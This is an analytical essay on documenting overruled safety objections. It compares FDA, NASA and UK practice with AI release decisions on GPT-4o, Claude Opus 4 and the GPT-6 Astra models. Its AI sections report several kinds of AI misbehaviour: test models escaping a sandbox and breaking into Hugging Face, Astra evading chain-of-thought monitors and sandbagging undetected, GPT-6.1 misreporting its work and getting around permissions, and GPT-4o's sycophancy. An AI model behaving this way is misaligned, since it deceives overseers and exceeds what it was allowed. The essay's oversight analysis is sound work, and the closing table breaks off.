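|---|---|
| Duty | Keep users' messages no longer than the service needs. Source: our published privacy principles. Weighable. |
| Shortfall | From 4 March we will store the messages of 2 million people for 30 days. |
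| Who raised it | A member of staff who works on privacy, on 24 February. The company secretary holds the name. |
| Objection | Seven days would catch at least 90% of the misuse that 30 days would catch. Stored messages can leak, and a court can order us to hand them over. |
| Change requested | Seven-day storage from launch. |
| Who overrode it | [Name], chief executive, on 27 February. |
| Why it was outweighed | We expect option B to cause 36 fewer incidents than a full release without storage, and 162 fewer than a six-week delay. Some misuse develops over several weeks, and we have not tested seven-day storage. The objector may be right. |
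| Still owed to users | We will announce the storage before launch and apologise for departing from our principles. We will not use the messages for training or advertising. We will delete them after 30 days, except those our monitors flag or the law requires us to keep, and publish the number of exceptions. If messages leak, we will tell the people affected within 72 hours and compensate them for their losses. |
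| First review | By 24 March, the test team will stage 100 misuse attempts and compare detection with 7 and 30 days of messages. If the objector's 90% figure holds, we will change to seven days by 31 March. |
| Expiry | Permission to store messages ends on 14 April unless the chief executive signs again, with current figures. We will then delete the remaining messages within seven days, with the same exceptions. |

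The first review uses staged attempts because there would be too few real ones. At two misuse incidents a week, with monitors that catch half, the company would have about three confirmed cases by 24 March, which isn't enough to estimate a 90% detection rate. The staged attempts need to include some that take several weeks, which the testers can simulate with backdated messages. Otherwise seven days would look better than it is.

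The objection about courts is realistic. In January 2026, a federal judge upheld an order for OpenAI to give news organisations 20 million anonymised ChatGPT logs in a copyright case. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026) reported that he rejected OpenAI's argument that it should be allowed to search the sample and produce only some of the conversations. The users weren't parties to the case. The order excluded temporary and deleted chats, according to the law firm Anderson Kill. Deleting messages promptly would therefore protect the invented company's users better than a promise of confidentiality. But a court can order a company to stop deleting messages during a lawsuit, and the announcement to users should mention this.

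## How drug regulators, NASA and the UK civil service record overruled objections

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), NASA and the British civil service all have procedures for recording staff objections that a superior overrules. At the FDA, specialist reviewers write down their opinions as part of the job. At NASA, staff have to request a formal dissent. In Britain, a senior official who objects to a spending decision can insist on a written order before carrying it out. AI developers could copy parts of all three procedures, though none has worked perfectly.

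### The FDA and aducanumab

Biogen's Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, sold as Aduhelm, removes amyloid plaques, which are protein deposits in the brain. Biogen tested it in two large, identical trials and stopped both in March 2019, after an interim analysis suggested they would fail. When Biogen analysed the data it had already collected, one trial showed a benefit. Patients on the high dose in that trial worsened by 0.39 points less on an 18-point scale of decline than those on placebo, a reduction of 22%. The other trial showed no benefit.

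Specialists in medicine, statistics and pharmacology at the FDA each wrote a review with a recommendation, so disagreements went on record without anyone having to file an objection. According to the agency's summary review by Dunn (2021), who headed its Office of Neuroscience, the clinical reviewer and the pharmacology team recommended standard approval. The statistical reviewer, Massie, recommended against approval, arguing that only the analyses planned in advance were valid and that these left one positive trial and one negative one. Massie also found no convincing link between plaque loss and slower decline in individual patients.

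The FDA's outside advisers had voted on the evidence on 6 November 2020:

| Question, in brief | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the positive trial, viewed alone, strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does a smaller early study support this? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Is there strong evidence of an effect on the biology of the disease? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Given everything, can the positive trial serve as the primary evidence? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

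The advisers' votes don't bind the agency. In his review, Dunn summarised Massie's case fairly fully and answered the point about individual patients. He cited the pharmacology team's view that such correlations are confounded because the trials randomised groups. Dunn accepted that the negative trial left real doubt, so he used a different route, accelerated approval. This lets the FDA license a drug for a serious disease based on its effect on an indirect measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit, provided the company then runs a trial to verify the benefit. Dunn concluded that plaque reduction was such a measure.

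The advisers never voted on that argument. On the day of the approval, Dunn acknowledged in a letter to the committee's chair that the meeting had not directly discussed accelerated approval (Dunn, 2021, *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer’s disease*). The same could easily happen to a release committee if its advisers rejected the claim that a model is safe and the chief executive then approved the release because rivals' models are just as dangerous. The record would contain the advisers' objection to the old reason but nothing from them on the new one. Anyone who changes the grounds for a decision after the review should send the new grounds to the reviewers.

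Senior officials discussed the plan on 26 April 2021. Most supported it, but Sylva Collins, who directed the Office of Biostatistics, argued that the evidence was insufficient for any type of approval, according to Fierce Biotech's *New FDA papers reveal internal split over Biogen's Aduhelm approval*. Patrizia Cavazzoni, the head of the FDA's drug centre, recorded in a memorandum that she disagreed with the statisticians' recommendation. MM+M's *Memos reveal extent of FDA’s internal discord over Aduhelm* quotes her memorandum and another official, who wrote that a new trial could take years and that patients might permanently lose brain cells and memory in the meantime.

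The FDA approved the drug on 7 June and published its documents in stages. The Hospitalist reported that one batch contained only Dunn's summary and two memoranda from senior officials who agreed with him. The statisticians' full review was still unpublished when FDA officials gave Reuters an interview, carried by Rappler. The public could read the agency's account of the objection before it could read the statisticians' review. A company that publishes both an objection and its own account of it should release them on the same day.

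The careful memoranda also showed little of how closely the agency had worked with Biogen. In *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and Energy and Commerce counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email discussions in a year. Staff kept no record of 66 of the calls and email exchanges. The FDA and Biogen also wrote the advisers' briefing document together. The FDA's internal review concluded that this was inappropriate when its offices disagreed so much, and the congressional investigators found that the document did not adequately represent the differing views. An AI company could have the same problem if its product team wrote the safety committee's briefing.

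Three of the 11 advisers resigned over the approval, according to The Fiji Times' *FDA documents show struggle over approval of new Alzheimer’s drug from Biogen*. Pink Sheet's *What Did US FDA Do Wrong In Its Review Of Aducanumab?* reported that Biogen later decided to give up the drug's licence and shut down the confirmatory trial, which had about 1,000 patients enrolled. The unfinished trial couldn't settle whether the statisticians had been right.

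### The FDA and Elevidys

Elevidys is a gene therapy from Sarepta Therapeutics for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited muscle-wasting disease that mostly affects boys. The therapy makes the body produce a shortened version of a muscle protein that patients lack. In May 2023 the FDA's advisers voted 8 to 6 for accelerated approval, but the agency's clinical, pharmacology and statistical reviewers did not recommend it.

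Peter Marks, who ran the FDA centre responsible for gene therapies, overruled the reviewers and signed a seven-page explanation, *Center Director Decisional Memo* (2023). He agreed with them that the main trial showed no benefit overall or in boys aged 6 to 7. He disagreed about boys aged 4 to 5, whose movement scores rose by an average of 4.3 points with the treatment and 1.9 with placebo. He conceded that the trial's plan had not specified a test for this age group, and that the data linking the protein to movement covered only eight treated boys. He limited the approval to ages 4 and 5, partly because the therapy can leave antibodies that may prevent a patient from having a better gene therapy later. This risk worried him most for older children.

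In the memorandum, Marks stated where he agreed with his staff, where he didn't, and which figures had persuaded him, so a reader could check his judgment against later evidence. He made the approval conditional on the results of another trial but did not write down which result would count as failure.

Sarepta asked for a much broader approval in December 2023, with results from 125 boys aged 4 to 7. The company had designed the trial to detect a difference of 2.2 points in the movement score after a year:

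| Average change over a year | Elevidys | Placebo | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement score, in points (main measure) | +2.57 | +1.92 | 0.65 (−0.45 to 1.74) |
| Time to rise from the floor, in seconds | −0.27 | +0.37 | −0.64 (−1.06 to −0.23) |
| Time to walk or run 10 metres, in seconds | −0.34 | +0.08 | −0.42 (−0.71 to −0.13) |

If the drug had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in the main measure about 24% of the time, so the trial had failed by its own standard. Among boys aged 4 to 5, the advantage that had persuaded Marks was 1.32 points, down from 2.4 in the earlier trial, and could also be due to chance. The two timed tests favoured Elevidys in both age groups.

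In FDA's *Office Director Memorandum*, Lola Fashoyin-Aje, who directed clinical evaluation for these therapies, backed her reviewers' recommendation to reject the application. Sarepta had not controlled for false positives on the nine other measures listed in the trial's plan, so she considered their results useful only for suggesting what to study next. If a drug has no effect and the measures are independent, the chance that at least one passes the usual 5% test is 1 − 0.95^9, or about 37%.

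Fashoyin-Aje also recorded the override in her own memorandum. She named Marks, identified the offices whose advice he was rejecting, and described the option the agency was giving up. She would have explored another trial in the boys most likely to benefit, and she thought such a trial would be very hard to run once the drug was widely approved. Her superior, Nicole Verdun, added a signed line agreeing with the recommendation to reject.

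Marks approved Elevidys in June 2024 for patients aged 4 and over, including those who could not walk, although Sarepta had supplied data on only eight such patients. In the second memorandum, *Center Director Decisional Memo* (2024), Marks admitted that the trial had missed its main measure. He relied instead on the biology of the disease, the shortage of treatments and the timed tests, some of which the FDA had accepted as the main measure for other Duchenne drugs.

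Marks didn't answer Fashoyin-Aje's point about false positives, although he had a reasonable reply. The *p*-values for the two timed tests in the table were 0.0025 and 0.0048, so both would pass even if the 5% limit were divided equally among all ten measures, giving 0.005 each. Choosing that correction after seeing the results is weaker than planning it beforehand, so she could have objected again, but they would have been arguing about the same issue. Marks also didn't mention the antibodies that had worried him a year earlier. A form with a separate line for each objection, and for each reason given in the previous decision, would have made both omissions obvious.

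The FDA published the memoranda, and outsiders soon cited them. BioPharma Dive reported that Marks had overruled three review teams and two senior officials, and Public Citizen, an advocacy group, quoted the clinical reviewers' statement that he was overriding them. In November 2025, the FDA restricted Elevidys to patients who can walk, after two patients who could not walk died of liver failure. The reviewers had opposed approval for patients who cannot walk because Sarepta had not demonstrated a benefit. Fashoyin-Aje had considered the known risks acceptable, and Marks had agreed with his staff on safety, though he noted that data on these patients was limited. A list of overruled objections therefore may not cover everything that could go wrong.

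### NASA's formal dissent procedure

NASA's procedure exists because warnings failed to reach the people who could act on them. In January 1986, engineers at the company that made the space shuttle's boosters advised against launching Challenger in unusually cold weather. Their managers reversed the advice, and a presidential commission later found that the officials who gave final approval did not know the engineers had objected. Challenger broke up shortly after launch. In 2003, while Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for images of damage to its wing. Managers did not obtain them, and the shuttle broke up on its way back to Earth. Seven astronauts died in each accident.

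The Columbia investigators recommended an engineering authority independent of the shuttle programme. According to NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*, the agency's technical authorities, who independently oversee projects in engineering, safety and health, grew out of this recommendation. The formal procedure came long after Challenger, so its link to that accident is less direct, but it addresses the same failure.

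NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023) defines a formal dissent as a substantive disagreement with a decision that someone judges is not in the agency's best interests, and important enough for higher-level managers to review promptly. According to NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs*, the dissenter must specifically ask NASA to record and resolve the disagreement. An objection that an engineer raises in a meeting and then drops may therefore go unrecorded. NASA used to call a formal dissent a "dissenting opinion", a term that now covers only informal disagreement.

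An earlier guide, NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*, and the 2023 presentation together describe these steps:

1. The person states the objection to the decision-maker, professionally and in good time.
2. If the person thinks the next level of management should hear it, he or she tells the decision-maker that it is a dissent.
3. When appropriate, the two sides set out the issue in a memorandum. A representative of each view approves the text, and the affected parties concur.
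4. The memorandum goes to the next level of management for a decision.
5. The dissent can move up through further levels, as far as the NASA Administrator, who heads the agency.

The technical authorities guide a dissent through this process, so the dissenter doesn't have to rely on the manager they are challenging. The third step is particularly useful because both sides approve the text, so neither can misrepresent the other's position. Writing it together may also reveal that they disagree about less than they thought.

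*Stifling Dissent*, by the US watchdog group POGO, distinguishes channels that only report dissent to an agency's leaders from those that investigate it and reach a conclusion. NASA's procedure is the second kind, which POGO found mostly at agencies where disagreements are technical. But the memorandum is written for managers, and the public may learn of a dissent only if a participant or an inquiry discloses it, so outsiders can't easily tell how often dissenters win.

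NASA also recognises that a procedure does little good if people are reluctant to use it. Its *Dissenting Opinions* tells managers to seek out disagreement and acknowledges past accidents in which decision-makers never heard technically sound views.

### Ministerial directions in the UK

In a British government department, the accounting officer is the official responsible for its spending, usually the permanent secretary, who is its most senior civil servant. The Treasury's rulebook, HM Treasury's *Managing Public Money*, sets the standards. The officer can object on four grounds:

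- **regularity:** whether the department has the legal authority to spend the money;
- **propriety:** whether the spending meets the expected standards of conduct;
- **value for money:** whether the benefits justify the cost;
- **feasibility:** whether the department can carry out the plan properly and on time.

According to the government's published collection, *Ministerial Directions*, the officer raises the problem with the minister and tries to resolve it. If the minister still wants to go ahead with a plan that falls short of the standards, the officer should ask for a formal written direction. The minister therefore both answers the objection and makes the decision. The officer then carries out the plan, but the minister becomes accountable for the spending, according to the think tank Institute for Government (2021). An expert quoted by Civil Service World called the direction "protection"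 for officials who later have to appear before a parliamentary committee.

Since 2011 the government has normally published ministerial directions unless the matter must stay confidential. It published none until 2015, when the Transport Secretary wanted to replace the Pacers, a fleet of ageing trains in northern England. His permanent secretary objected that this was poor value for money, and the minister instructed him to proceed. The Institute for Government, a think tank, doubted in *One direction* that this showed a crisis between ministers and officials, since most directions have entirely legitimate reasons. A minister may reasonably give passengers' comfort more weight than the Treasury's method gives it.

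Ministerial directions are rare. The Institute for Government's *Sense of direction* counted 55 between 1990 and some point after the May 2015 election, most of them about value for money. Ministers issued 19 in 2020, during the pandemic, up from an average of fewer than three a year over the previous decade. No other year between 1990 and 2022 had more than nine. The government has published at least one every year from 2018 to 2026.

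A direction gets much of its force from being rare. Gus O'Donnell, a former head of the civil service, called it the "nuclear option". That reputation also discourages officials from requesting one over an ordinary disagreement, so a low count may mean that ministers listen to objections or that officials are reluctant to ask for directions.

### What AI developers can copy

The FDA's practice of having each discipline write its own recommendation is the easiest to copy. In the invented company from earlier sections, the privacy engineer had to object to storing messages for 30 days on her own initiative. If the privacy, security and misuse teams each had to submit a page before every release, raising that objection would have been part of her job. The decision-maker should also write an explanation like the one Marks signed, which OpenAI's framework doesn't require of its chief executive.

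NASA's joint memorandum is worth the extra effort for serious disputes, but a company has far fewer levels above the decision-maker. If the chief executive has decided, only the board is higher. A company would need a board member who can answer within a day or two, and someone outside the launch team to handle the dissent.

The British procedure could work almost unchanged. The company would name the head of safety as the officer who must either confirm that a release meets the company's standards or ask for an instruction. The four grounds translate fairly naturally into the law, the company's published commitments, whether the benefits justify the risk, and whether the safeguards will be ready. For the release with 30 days of stored messages, the instruction might read:

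> The head of safety has told me that this release departs from our published privacy principles. I instruct her to proceed on 4 March. I am responsible for the departure and have attached my reasons.

The instruction should be available only for weighable duties, never for absolute bars.

These procedures need not delay a release for long. The FDA took seven months to approve aducanumab after its advisers voted, and six months to decide on the wider use of Elevidys. That is longer than most AI developers would wait, but the FDA spent most of that time evaluating the evidence. A written instruction can be a single page, and British ministers issued 19 in a year when they were making decisions unusually fast. A company could require an answer to each serious objection within 48 hours, and hold the launch until the answer arrives.

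Private AI companies will find publication harder to copy. The FDA and the British government have legal duties of disclosure, and legislators can question them about anything they leave out. Even so, it took an 18-month congressional investigation to establish how the FDA had worked with Biogen. A private company that promises to publish its overrides can stop when one becomes embarrassing, unless a law or contract prevents it. A realistic first step would be to publish the number of written instructions each year and the ground for each, and to give the full text to the board and any outside auditor.

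Marks was also judging another organisation's product, whereas a chief executive who overrules the safety team usually gains from the launch. Marks and his reviewers disagreed about whether the evidence met the same legal test, "substantial evidence of effectiveness". AI companies often have no equally settled standard for an acceptable release, so an objector should quote the commitment or threshold that she thinks the release would breach.

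### Whether these records changed later decisions

The evidence that objections influence the decision being made is stronger than the evidence that records of them change later decisions. After FDA advisers voted against aducanumab, agency officials told Reuters that the advisers' opposition was a "reset point" that led them to consider accelerated approval. The vote changed the grounds for approval and led to a requirement for another trial, but the drug still went on sale.

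Marks overruled staff twice on Elevidys, so the case directly tests whether recording one override prevents another. The first record made his second decision easier to criticise but did not prevent it. In 2024, Fashoyin-Aje pointed out that the original approval had also been an override, and that the new trial had not verified the benefit predicted at that approval. Marks had her analysis and overruled the staff again, for a much larger group of patients.

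Partly because of the aducanumab files, the FDA's internal review and the two House committees both recommended better meeting records and clearer rules for joint briefing documents. By August 2022, more than a year after its own review, the FDA was still working on these changes.

The sources cited here include no count of dissents at NASA and no case in which an old dissent there changed a later decision. POGO found few public examples across US agencies of dissent channels leading to a change or even a serious reconsideration. Some successes probably stay private, since a manager who accepts an objection early has little reason to announce it.

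The British figures have the same problem. The Institute for Government says that ministers who hear such warnings normally look for other options. If so, the requirement to sign a public instruction may have most of its effect by leading ministers to drop plans before they sign one, but nobody has counted the dropped plans. An AI company could collect this evidence with little extra work by also logging the objections that succeeded, with the release plan before and after each one.

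## What published AI release decisions show

AI developers publish blog posts, system cards and statements to reporters, but not decision records. An outsider has to infer from these which duties conflicted, which options the company considered, what it gave up, who decided, and what would make it reconsider. Four decisions from 2025 and 2026 left enough material to attempt this. OpenAI released a ChatGPT update and withdrew it within days. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with safeguards that it wasn't sure the model needed. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with limits on its cybersecurity functions, and a few weeks later decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra.

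### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

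OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through. The company had four main kinds of check:

- automated tests of skills such as maths and coding, and of personality;
- hands-on sessions by experienced staff, known informally as "vibe checks";
- safety tests, which could block a launch but mostly covered harm by malicious users;
- an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and OpenAI studied their reactions, including thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

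OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test for it. The company had to decide whether to hold back an apparently popular update solely because of the testers' impressions. It launched the update, and a week later admitted that this was "the wrong call".

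OpenAI had a stated principle discouraging sycophancy in its Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave. No other safety duty competed with that principle, only an update that users seemed to like. The dispute was mostly over a factual question, whether the model had got worse, as the testers suspected, or improved, as the measurements suggested.

OpenAI trusted the measurements, but they were badly suited to detecting this fault. The update had added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The A/B test that the model passed relied partly on the same ratings, so it could favour agreeable answers too.

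Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to give test results more weight than hands-on checks. That criticism is fair for this launch, but it is harder to turn into a rule because OpenAI hasn't disclosed how often testers were uneasy about an update that turned out well. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If testers were uneasy about all of them, their unease was weak evidence against this one. A decision log would record how often testers were uneasy and how each update turned out.

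OpenAI describes a choice between launching and withholding. It could also have spent a few days checking the testers' impression with a measurement, for example by giving the old and new versions the same 200 false statements and counting how often each agreed. OpenAI has since planned an opt-in "alpha" phase for some updates, which is another option between launching and withholding.

OpenAI published no condition in advance for withdrawing the update. Staff monitored early use and feedback for two days, and by Sunday they thought it was clear there was a problem. That was quick, but OpenAI doesn't explain what result would have been bad enough to withdraw the update. Its release notes also contained too little about the changes for outsiders to know what to look for.

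Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence is qualitative, and to explain the known limitations of each update. Of the four cases, this one has the fullest published account of a concern that the company overrode. But OpenAI wrote that account after a public failure. If users had remained happy, it would have had little reason to mention the testers' unease, so the lack of similar posts about other launches doesn't show that their testers had no concerns.

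### Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), one of the levels into which its policy at the time grouped safeguards. All its earlier models had the baseline safeguards, ASL-2. ASL-3 added stronger protection against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic said in its announcement that it had not yet determined whether Claude Opus 4 required ASL-3.

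Section 1.2 of Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives the reasons. After launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the company decided to apply the stricter safeguards to its next most advanced model whether or not it had established that they were necessary. It wanted to be ready before they were required, and it expected to need practice running them. Claude Opus 4 then did clearly better than its predecessor on some tests related to these weapons. Some outside testers also reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried.

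Anthropic therefore made two decisions, one to prepare the safeguards and one to switch them on for this model. The test results can explain only the decision to switch them on. The report gives no date for the decision to prepare them, and a proper record would have a separate entry for each decision.

It is also unclear how far the safeguards were voluntary. The announcement describes them as a proactive choice and says the policy allowed Anthropic to use a higher standard than it was sure it needed. But the version of the policy effective from 14 May 2025 also committed Anthropic to treating a model as having crossed a threshold if tests couldn't show that it was sufficiently below it. Under this rule, Anthropic would have to show that the model was below the threshold before dropping the safeguards, whereas it could drop voluntary ones at any time. A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic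 is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* was understandably confused about the difference between reaching ASL-3 and being treated as if the model had reached it.

The wording of the threshold also varies. In the policy's summary, the threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training to "create/obtain and deploy" such weapons. The safeguards report uses "obtaining, producing, or deploying" instead. Read literally, the second version is easier to reach, because help with one stage would be enough. The difference may not have affected this decision, but a later reader trying to establish whether the model had crossed the threshold would need to know which wording applied.

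Anthropic openly acknowledged the drawbacks of its main new safeguard, a set of programs called classifiers that check prompts and answers and block a narrow range of dangerous material. They would inevitably block some legitimate work and add "moderate" computing costs, but the report's discussion of the classifiers gives no figure for either. Anthropic offered exemptions to organisations it had vetted, which reduced the disruption for some scientists. It also ran slower checks on conversations after they had taken place, subject to limits on data retention and privacy, but did not explain how much detection it lost because of those limits.

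Anthropic did better at documenting what the decision didn't cover. The classifiers initially dealt only with biological weapons, and Anthropic aimed to stop only systematic jailbreaks, which work across many dangerous questions. Someone who read only that ASL-3 was active could easily assume the protections were much broader. Anthropic also left out details of the attacks it considered most likely, explaining that it wanted to avoid encouraging attempts.

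In the documents, Anthropic compares ASL-2 with ASL-3 and rules out the need for ASL-4, but doesn't discuss delaying the model until it had finished the evaluation. The company observed that evaluation takes longer as models approach a threshold, so the wait might have been long, but it gave neither an estimate nor a reason why users needed the model in May. It would reconsider the safeguards if it concluded that Claude Opus 4 was below the threshold, but it set no deadline for that decision and named no one to make it.

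### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI explained its release of Astra in several posts over nearly four weeks. The background was a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models under test escaped an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but it was expected to be even better at cyberattacks.

- **7 August:** OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability. It had reached this conclusion the night before. It paused Astra work that didn't yet meet stricter security controls.
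- **18 August:** OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. The company's largest planned training run was still on hold.
- **28 August:** OpenAI restarted that run.
- **1 September:** OpenAI classified Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release.
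- **3 September:** OpenAI released it. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that organisations in the company's Daybreak access programme would get it first and paying customers "in the coming days".

The central conflict was between helping defenders and stopping attackers, and OpenAI wrote about it openly. *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, warned that the safeguards would cause more friction than OpenAI ultimately wanted and could block legitimate work, including defensive security work. Only a small group of testers would get the advanced cyber functions at first, and other defenders would follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The post made clear which users were disadvantaged and why, but OpenAI set no date or test result for widening access, so a hospital's security team couldn't tell whether to expect access in two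 weeks or six months.

#### The rule on halting development

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes Critical capabilities as able to introduce "unprecedented new pathways to severe harm". Under the framework, OpenAI was to halt further development at that level in cybersecurity until it had specified the safeguards and security controls that such a model needs. OpenAI quoted the definition in its posts of 7 August and 1 September, but it didn't mention the halt in those posts or in the post of 18 August.

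OpenAI could argue that it specified the safeguards on 7 August, when it listed isolated test environments, restricted network access, stronger protection of the model's weights and universal monitoring. If so, it needed to stop only the work that fell short, which it did. But in its 18 August post, OpenAI reported that it had defined stronger requirements over several weeks and had started to implement them, without saying when it finished defining them. Some Astra training and evaluations continued. A stricter reader could question whether the specification was complete on 7 August and argue that all development should have stopped until it was.

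The two-week pause doesn't settle this. OpenAI didn't publish its start or end date, so outsiders can't tell whether it began before anyone suspected that Astra might be Critical. The pause also covered only certain training. None of this establishes a breach, but a three-line record of when the specification was complete, who approved it, and what continued in the meantime could have resolved the question.

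The published reasons for restarting the largest run are also incomplete. On 18 August, OpenAI wanted to assess the behaviour of models in smaller runs, validate its safeguards and obtain more evidence of alignment before proceeding. Amelia Glaese, a vice president, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that workloads would stay paused for "as long as it takes" to meet the requirements. The run resumed ten days later. OpenAI said the new safety and security requirements were in place, but it didn't report what the smaller runs had found. The evidence may well have been good, but outsiders can't check because nobody had published a pass mark.

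OpenAI's new monitoring rules set precise conditions for pausing an activity. A likely violation of a critical security boundary pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The conditions specify an event, a deadline, the people who must act and a default. OpenAI published no equivalent for the decision to release Astra.

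#### What the figures support

OpenAI gave far more evidence for Astra than for its 2025 update. In OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and other monitoring are meant to catch requests that the model doesn't refuse, but the post gives no combined figure for all the layers, so readers cannot tell how much residual risk OpenAI accepted.

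Another test recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face incident, with bait for a model that tends to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol took the bait in 56% of tests in one setting, and Astra never did. The text of the post doesn't give the number of tests. If Astra was tested 20 times, a true rate of up to about 14% would still be plausible at the usual 95% level, but with 300 tests the limit would be about 1%.

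On 1 September, OpenAI presented monitoring of Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, as a further layer of protection. The most important qualification came two days later, on launch day, when OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that this monitoring worked less well on Astra than on its predecessor. Astra had more control over what it wrote and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could sometimes do so during sabotage tasks, and could deliberately underperform in tests without detection.

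OpenAI answered that these results came mostly from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was better aligned overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. In effect, OpenAI accepted weaker monitoring because it was more confident in how the model would behave.

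This trade is reasonable if the evidence about conduct doesn't depend on the monitoring. It may partly depend on it, because a model that can underperform unnoticed could make some tests misleading. Transformer, an AI news publication, quoted OpenAI's admission in the system card that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, the company "would likely be unable to catch it". It also quoted Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI and was "very worried" that Astra was already doing this on safety tasks it disliked. OpenAI's published tests don't confirm his suspicion, but his job makes it relevant, and OpenAI's launch summary doesn't address it. Outsiders also can't tell whether he took part in the release review, which would make his objection a dissent.

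OpenAI deserves credit for publishing an unfavourable result on launch day. The company said it took the trend seriously and was still investigating. It could also have set a revisit condition stating how much worse monitoring could get before it would hold back a model or restrict this one.

#### Who took part

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that, according to a White House official, OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay. There was also a voluntary federal review process, but its details were not public, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), so outsiders can't tell whether officials asked for changes. Measure 7.2 of the EU Code requires a developer to tell the AI Office whether outside parties influenced its decision to proceed.

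Axios also reported that several senior safety staff had recently left OpenAI, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. Saachi Jain held that post by late September. The reports don't connect the departures with Astra, but this turnover shows why a record needs names as well as job titles. Andrew Freedman, who runs an AI safety non-profit, thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort and that more researchers would have left without a pause. If OpenAI paused partly to keep staff, that reason belongs in the record with the safety reasons.

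### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain said in a statement to reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what it was authorised to do and for telling users what work it had done.

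Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its authorised scope and avoiding "laziness", which means giving up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 was less lazy than earlier models. For example, an agent asked to update a customer database may find that it lacks permission to open one file. A lazy agent would leave the rest of the job undone, while an overly persistent one would look for another way into the file. A good agent would finish what it can and ask about the file, but training that rewards finished tasks may also reward getting around the restriction.

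This does a better job than many release announcements of stating what conflicted and what was given up. OpenAI gave up a more persistent product because it valued authorisation and honest reporting more highly. Persistence mainly makes a product more useful, so the conflict was between safety and product quality.

The evidence for GPT-6.1 Astra is much thinner than for GPT-6 Astra, where a reader could at least compare 91.5% with 59%. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose its actions. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* added that it sometimes continued without asking permission and used external tools when this was unsafe. Neither article gives a rate for these behaviours,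 the number of tests or the level that would have been acceptable.

OpenAI also didn't explain why it rejected a limited release. It could have offered GPT-6.1 without external tools, for instance, or required the user's approval for each important action. GPT-6 Astra already had a monitor that paused suspicious tasks, and it's unclear why the same monitor wasn't enough for GPT-6.1. One possible reason is that it would have paused tasks too often for the product to be useful. An explanation would interest other developers who face the same problem.

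OpenAI's decision is hard to classify. Mint wrote that the company had scrapped the October release, while Rai wrote that it had shelved it. In November, OpenAI cited GPT-6.1 as an example of holding back a model when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. That suggests a delay, but OpenAI gave no date or measured value at which it would reconsider. Based on the public evidence, the model should be classified as withheld.

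The main reports required by law are due only when a model goes on the market, so a developer that withholds a model can win praise for caution without showing any results. It could also cite safety as the reason for delaying a product that wasn't good enough. There is no evidence that OpenAI did so here, but a company that wants outsiders to believe its safety reasons should publish at least the test the model failed, the model's score and the required score.

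OpenAI said that the agent that had reached an outside chatbot during training on 20 September was a different model from the one in the announcement, though many readers would connect the two.

### The four decisions compared

A blank cell in this table means that the company's public explanations, as described above, contain no clear answer.

| Question | GPT-4o update | Claude Opus 4 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Astra |
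|---|---|---|---|---|
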